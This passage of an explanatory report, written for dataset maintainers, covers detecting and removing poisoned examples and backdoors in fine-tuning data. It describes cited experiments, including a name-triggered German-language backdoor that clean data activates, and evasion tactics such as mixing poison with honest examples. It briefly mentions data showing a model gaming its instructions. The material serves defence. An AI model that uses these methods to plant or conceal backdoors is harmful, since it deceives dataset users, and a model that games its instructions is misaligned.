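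Even the Mistral result, the better of the two, isn't good enough to find rare poison efficiently. If the scores of honest and poisoned examples follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that flags 5 per cent of honest examples would catch about 47 per cent of the poisoned ones with the Mistral result and 10 per cent with the Qwen result.

Reddy and colleagues also scored a public collection of 939,343 examples that nobody had deliberately poisoned, and removed the 20 per cent that most resembled unsafe answers. An automated attack to make the trained model answer harmful requests then succeeded 37 per cent of the time, down from 47.7 per cent. When a language-model judge chose which 20 per cent to remove, the attack succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time. The scoring took 61 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, scoring the example dataset would take 26 minutes on one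 processor, but removing 20 per cent of it would discard 10,000 examples.

For most filters, checking the flagged examples by hand would cost far more than running the filter. The table applies the published rates to the example dataset.

| Filter | Obvious poison caught | Subtle poison caught | Honest examples flagged | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, Draganov and colleagues | 100% | 4–5% | 1,800 | 60 hours |
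| Language-model judge, Draganov and colleagues | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 3,900 | 130 hours |
| Highest loss, Wan and colleagues | 50% | not tested | about 3,100 | about 104 hours |
| Spread of gradients, Zhao and colleagues, worst dataset | 100% | not tested | 4,000–4,800 | 133–160 hours |

### Screening whole contributors

If the dataset records who wrote each example, the maintainer can average a weak filter's scores over everything an account submitted. A filter that separates honest from poisoned examples only as well as in the Qwen test catches 2.5 per cent of the poisoned examples when it flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. Averaging over an account's 50 examples divides the random variation by √50, or about seven, while an account that submits only poisoned examples keeps its full difference from the honest average. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest accounts would then catch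 62 per cent of such malicious accounts. It would wrongly flag about ten people, whose 500 examples the maintainer could read in 17 hours.

These figures are calculated rather than measured, because Reddy and colleagues scored examples individually. They also hold only if one person's scores vary independently, but people have habits and favourite subjects. If differences between contributors caused only a tenth of the variance in scores, the detection rate would fall from 62 to 11 per cent. An attacker could also mix 10 poisoned examples with 40 honest ones in each account. This would reduce the rate to about 4 per cent even if scores did vary independently, but submitting 100 poisoned examples would take ten accounts instead of two.

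A more direct test is to train the model with and without a contributor's data, as Malkani did with hospitals. Testing 1,000 contributors one at a time would take 1,000 training runs. But if the maintainer already knows the unwanted behaviour and one account caused it, each run can leave out half of the remaining suspects. If the behaviour disappears, the culprit is in the half left out. Ten runs are enough to find one account among 1,000.

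If several accounts are malicious, excluding half of them may still leave enough poisoned data to plant the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues found that success rates can also vary widely by chance, so a maintainer would have to repeat each test.

### Poison that clean data activates

One way to screen a contributor's examples is to train a model on them alone and see whether it misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can miss a backdoor completely, because some poison works only after clean data is added.

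In their first experiment, they told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers. Every request began with the name Michael, and no list contained a German word. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these examples never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined data answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name.

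Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the researchers trained on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as they had used for the largest mixture, the model still gave no German answers. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples, again without clean data, produced at most 4 per cent German answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all or none of the data was poisoned.

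This experiment relies on the same model writing the poison and learning from it, but the second one doesn't. In the second, the researchers answered requests from Michael with outdated bird names from a book published in 1838, and requests from other users with names from the same book that are still current. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, 8.1 per cent of its answers to general questions from Michael sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century, and this rose to 71.9 per cent when 20,000 clean examples were added. The researchers found that the model judging these answers was lenient, so the exact rates are uncertain, but answers to users with other names seldom showed the effect.

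The researchers found the same pattern with an image classifier. They labelled 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 and added a white patch to each. The classifier then classified 9.8 per cent of other digits with the patch as 7. This rose to 60.5 per cent when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. Every run had the same number of training steps.

A simple regression model offers an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always appear together, so the unwanted behaviour could belong to either. Let u be the strength with which the model links the behaviour to the task and v the strength with which it links it to the trigger. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones of the same kind, training minimises

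n_p(1 − u − v)² + n_c u² + a u² + c v².

The first term is small when the task and trigger together predict the behaviour in the poisoned examples. The second penalises linking the behaviour to the task, because clean examples contain the task without the behaviour. The last two terms represent the tendency of training to keep the model close to the original. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task takes up much more of the input than a single name, so a small change is enough to link the behaviour to the task.

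An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so only v affects the answer. Solving for v gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives v of about 0.03 and u of about 0.96. The model has learned the behaviour but linked it to number lists. Adding 100,000 clean lists lowers u to about 0.01 and raises v to 0.76, so the behaviour appears whenever someone mentions Michael.

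The general version of the formula replaces n_c with q × n_c, where q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. Unrelated data have a q of zero and provide no contrast. This fits the experiments with number lists and bird names, where using general instructions in place of the clean data produced no effect. In another test, with examples of a model gaming its instructions, general instructions still had an effect, though a weaker one. The formula also explains why more clean data can't make up for too little poison. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

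Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models on poison they had constructed, and most attacks in other studies work without clean data. But their result means that a maintainer can't declare an example or a contributor harmless just because the data does nothing alone. In a community dataset, the clean examples that activate the poison may come from honest people writing about the same task. Comparing training runs with and without a contributor's data avoids this mistake, as long as everyone else's data stays in both runs. The maintainer still has to know which behaviour and trigger to test.

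### Testing the finished model

Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors because they seldom include the trigger. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. If the trigger is an invented word, the test will never include it.

Some scanners try to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself, but they assume it is a word or sequence of words. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) looked for attacks in which a whole task acts as the trigger. For example, one poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in most of the verses it wrote.

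Their method needs access to the model from before fine-tuning. It compares the old and new models' next-word predictions on 141 tasks and picks the three where they differ most. It then generates 90 answers per task from each model and looks for wording that appears in at least 60 per cent of the new model's answers and none of the old one's.

The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked at least 60 per cent of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models. The test needs little compute, since generating the new model's answers for three tasks took about seven minutes on one graphics processor.

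A broad community dataset would make the search harder. When the training data covered 100 ordinary tasks instead of 20, the method identified the right task in at most 2 of 12 models, down from 8. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8. But when Sun and colleagues left the poisoned task off the list of tasks, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also can't find a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase, unless a test prompt contains that phrase.

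Questioning the model has similar limits. Draganov and colleagues asked models about their favourite things and had another model judge whether something seemed wrong. The judge flagged every test of models poisoned without a trigger, but also 30 per cent of tests on a clean model. Questioning did substantially worse when the poisoned model showed its preference only after a trigger. An automated auditing program that held longer conversations barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

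A dataset's maintainer has an advantage over an outside auditor because the maintainer has the data, and the trigger must be somewhere in it. They can collect names, odd phrases and formatting that appear mainly in a few accounts' examples, insert each into ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change. This could uncover a trigger that is a rare phrase or a name such as Michael, but probably not one that is a writing style.

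### After finding a backdoor

The maintainer can find the examples responsible for bad behaviour much more easily after finding a prompt that sets it off. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 training examples, 5 per cent of them poisoned. A method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100 per cent precision, while methods that compared gradients did poorly. All the poisoned examples began with the same two letters, so anyone who knew the trigger could also have found them with a text search. Tracing bad behaviour back to training examples is more useful when the trigger has no fixed wording.

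The maintainer should then set aside everything from the accounts involved, search the rest of the dataset for similar examples and retrain from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Removing only some of the poisoned examples may not be enough. After Wan and colleagues removed half of theirs, the attack still succeeded about a third of the time.

Training the poisoned model further on clean examples takes fewer resources, but a small amount of this training often fails to remove the backdoor. Kim and Lee tried it with 128 clean examples. They also tested a defence that plants four harmless backdoors during fine-tuning, then trains the model to answer normally when those triggers appear. They hoped the attacker's backdoor would become entangled with the harmless ones and disappear with them. The table shows how often Llama2-7B gave rude answers after each attacker's trigger.

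| Trigger | No defence | After 128 clean examples | With planted backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare two-letter token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Inserted sentence about a film | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Style of GPT-4o | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% |

The planted backdoors worked well here, but on a smaller model, increasing their number from four to six brought attack success rates back up to between 38.5 and 97.2 per cent. The defence also has to be in place when the model first trains on the poisoned data, so using it after discovering the poison means retraining anyway. It makes most sense when the maintainer suspects poison but can't find it.

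Souly and colleagues nearly erased a backdoor with a much larger amount of clean training, using 100,000 clean examples after the poison, but at that scale retraining without the poison takes about as much compute and is more reliable. People who downloaded the dataset earlier will have to retrain too. The maintainer should publish the trigger and the identifiers of every removed example so that these users can check whether their models are affected.
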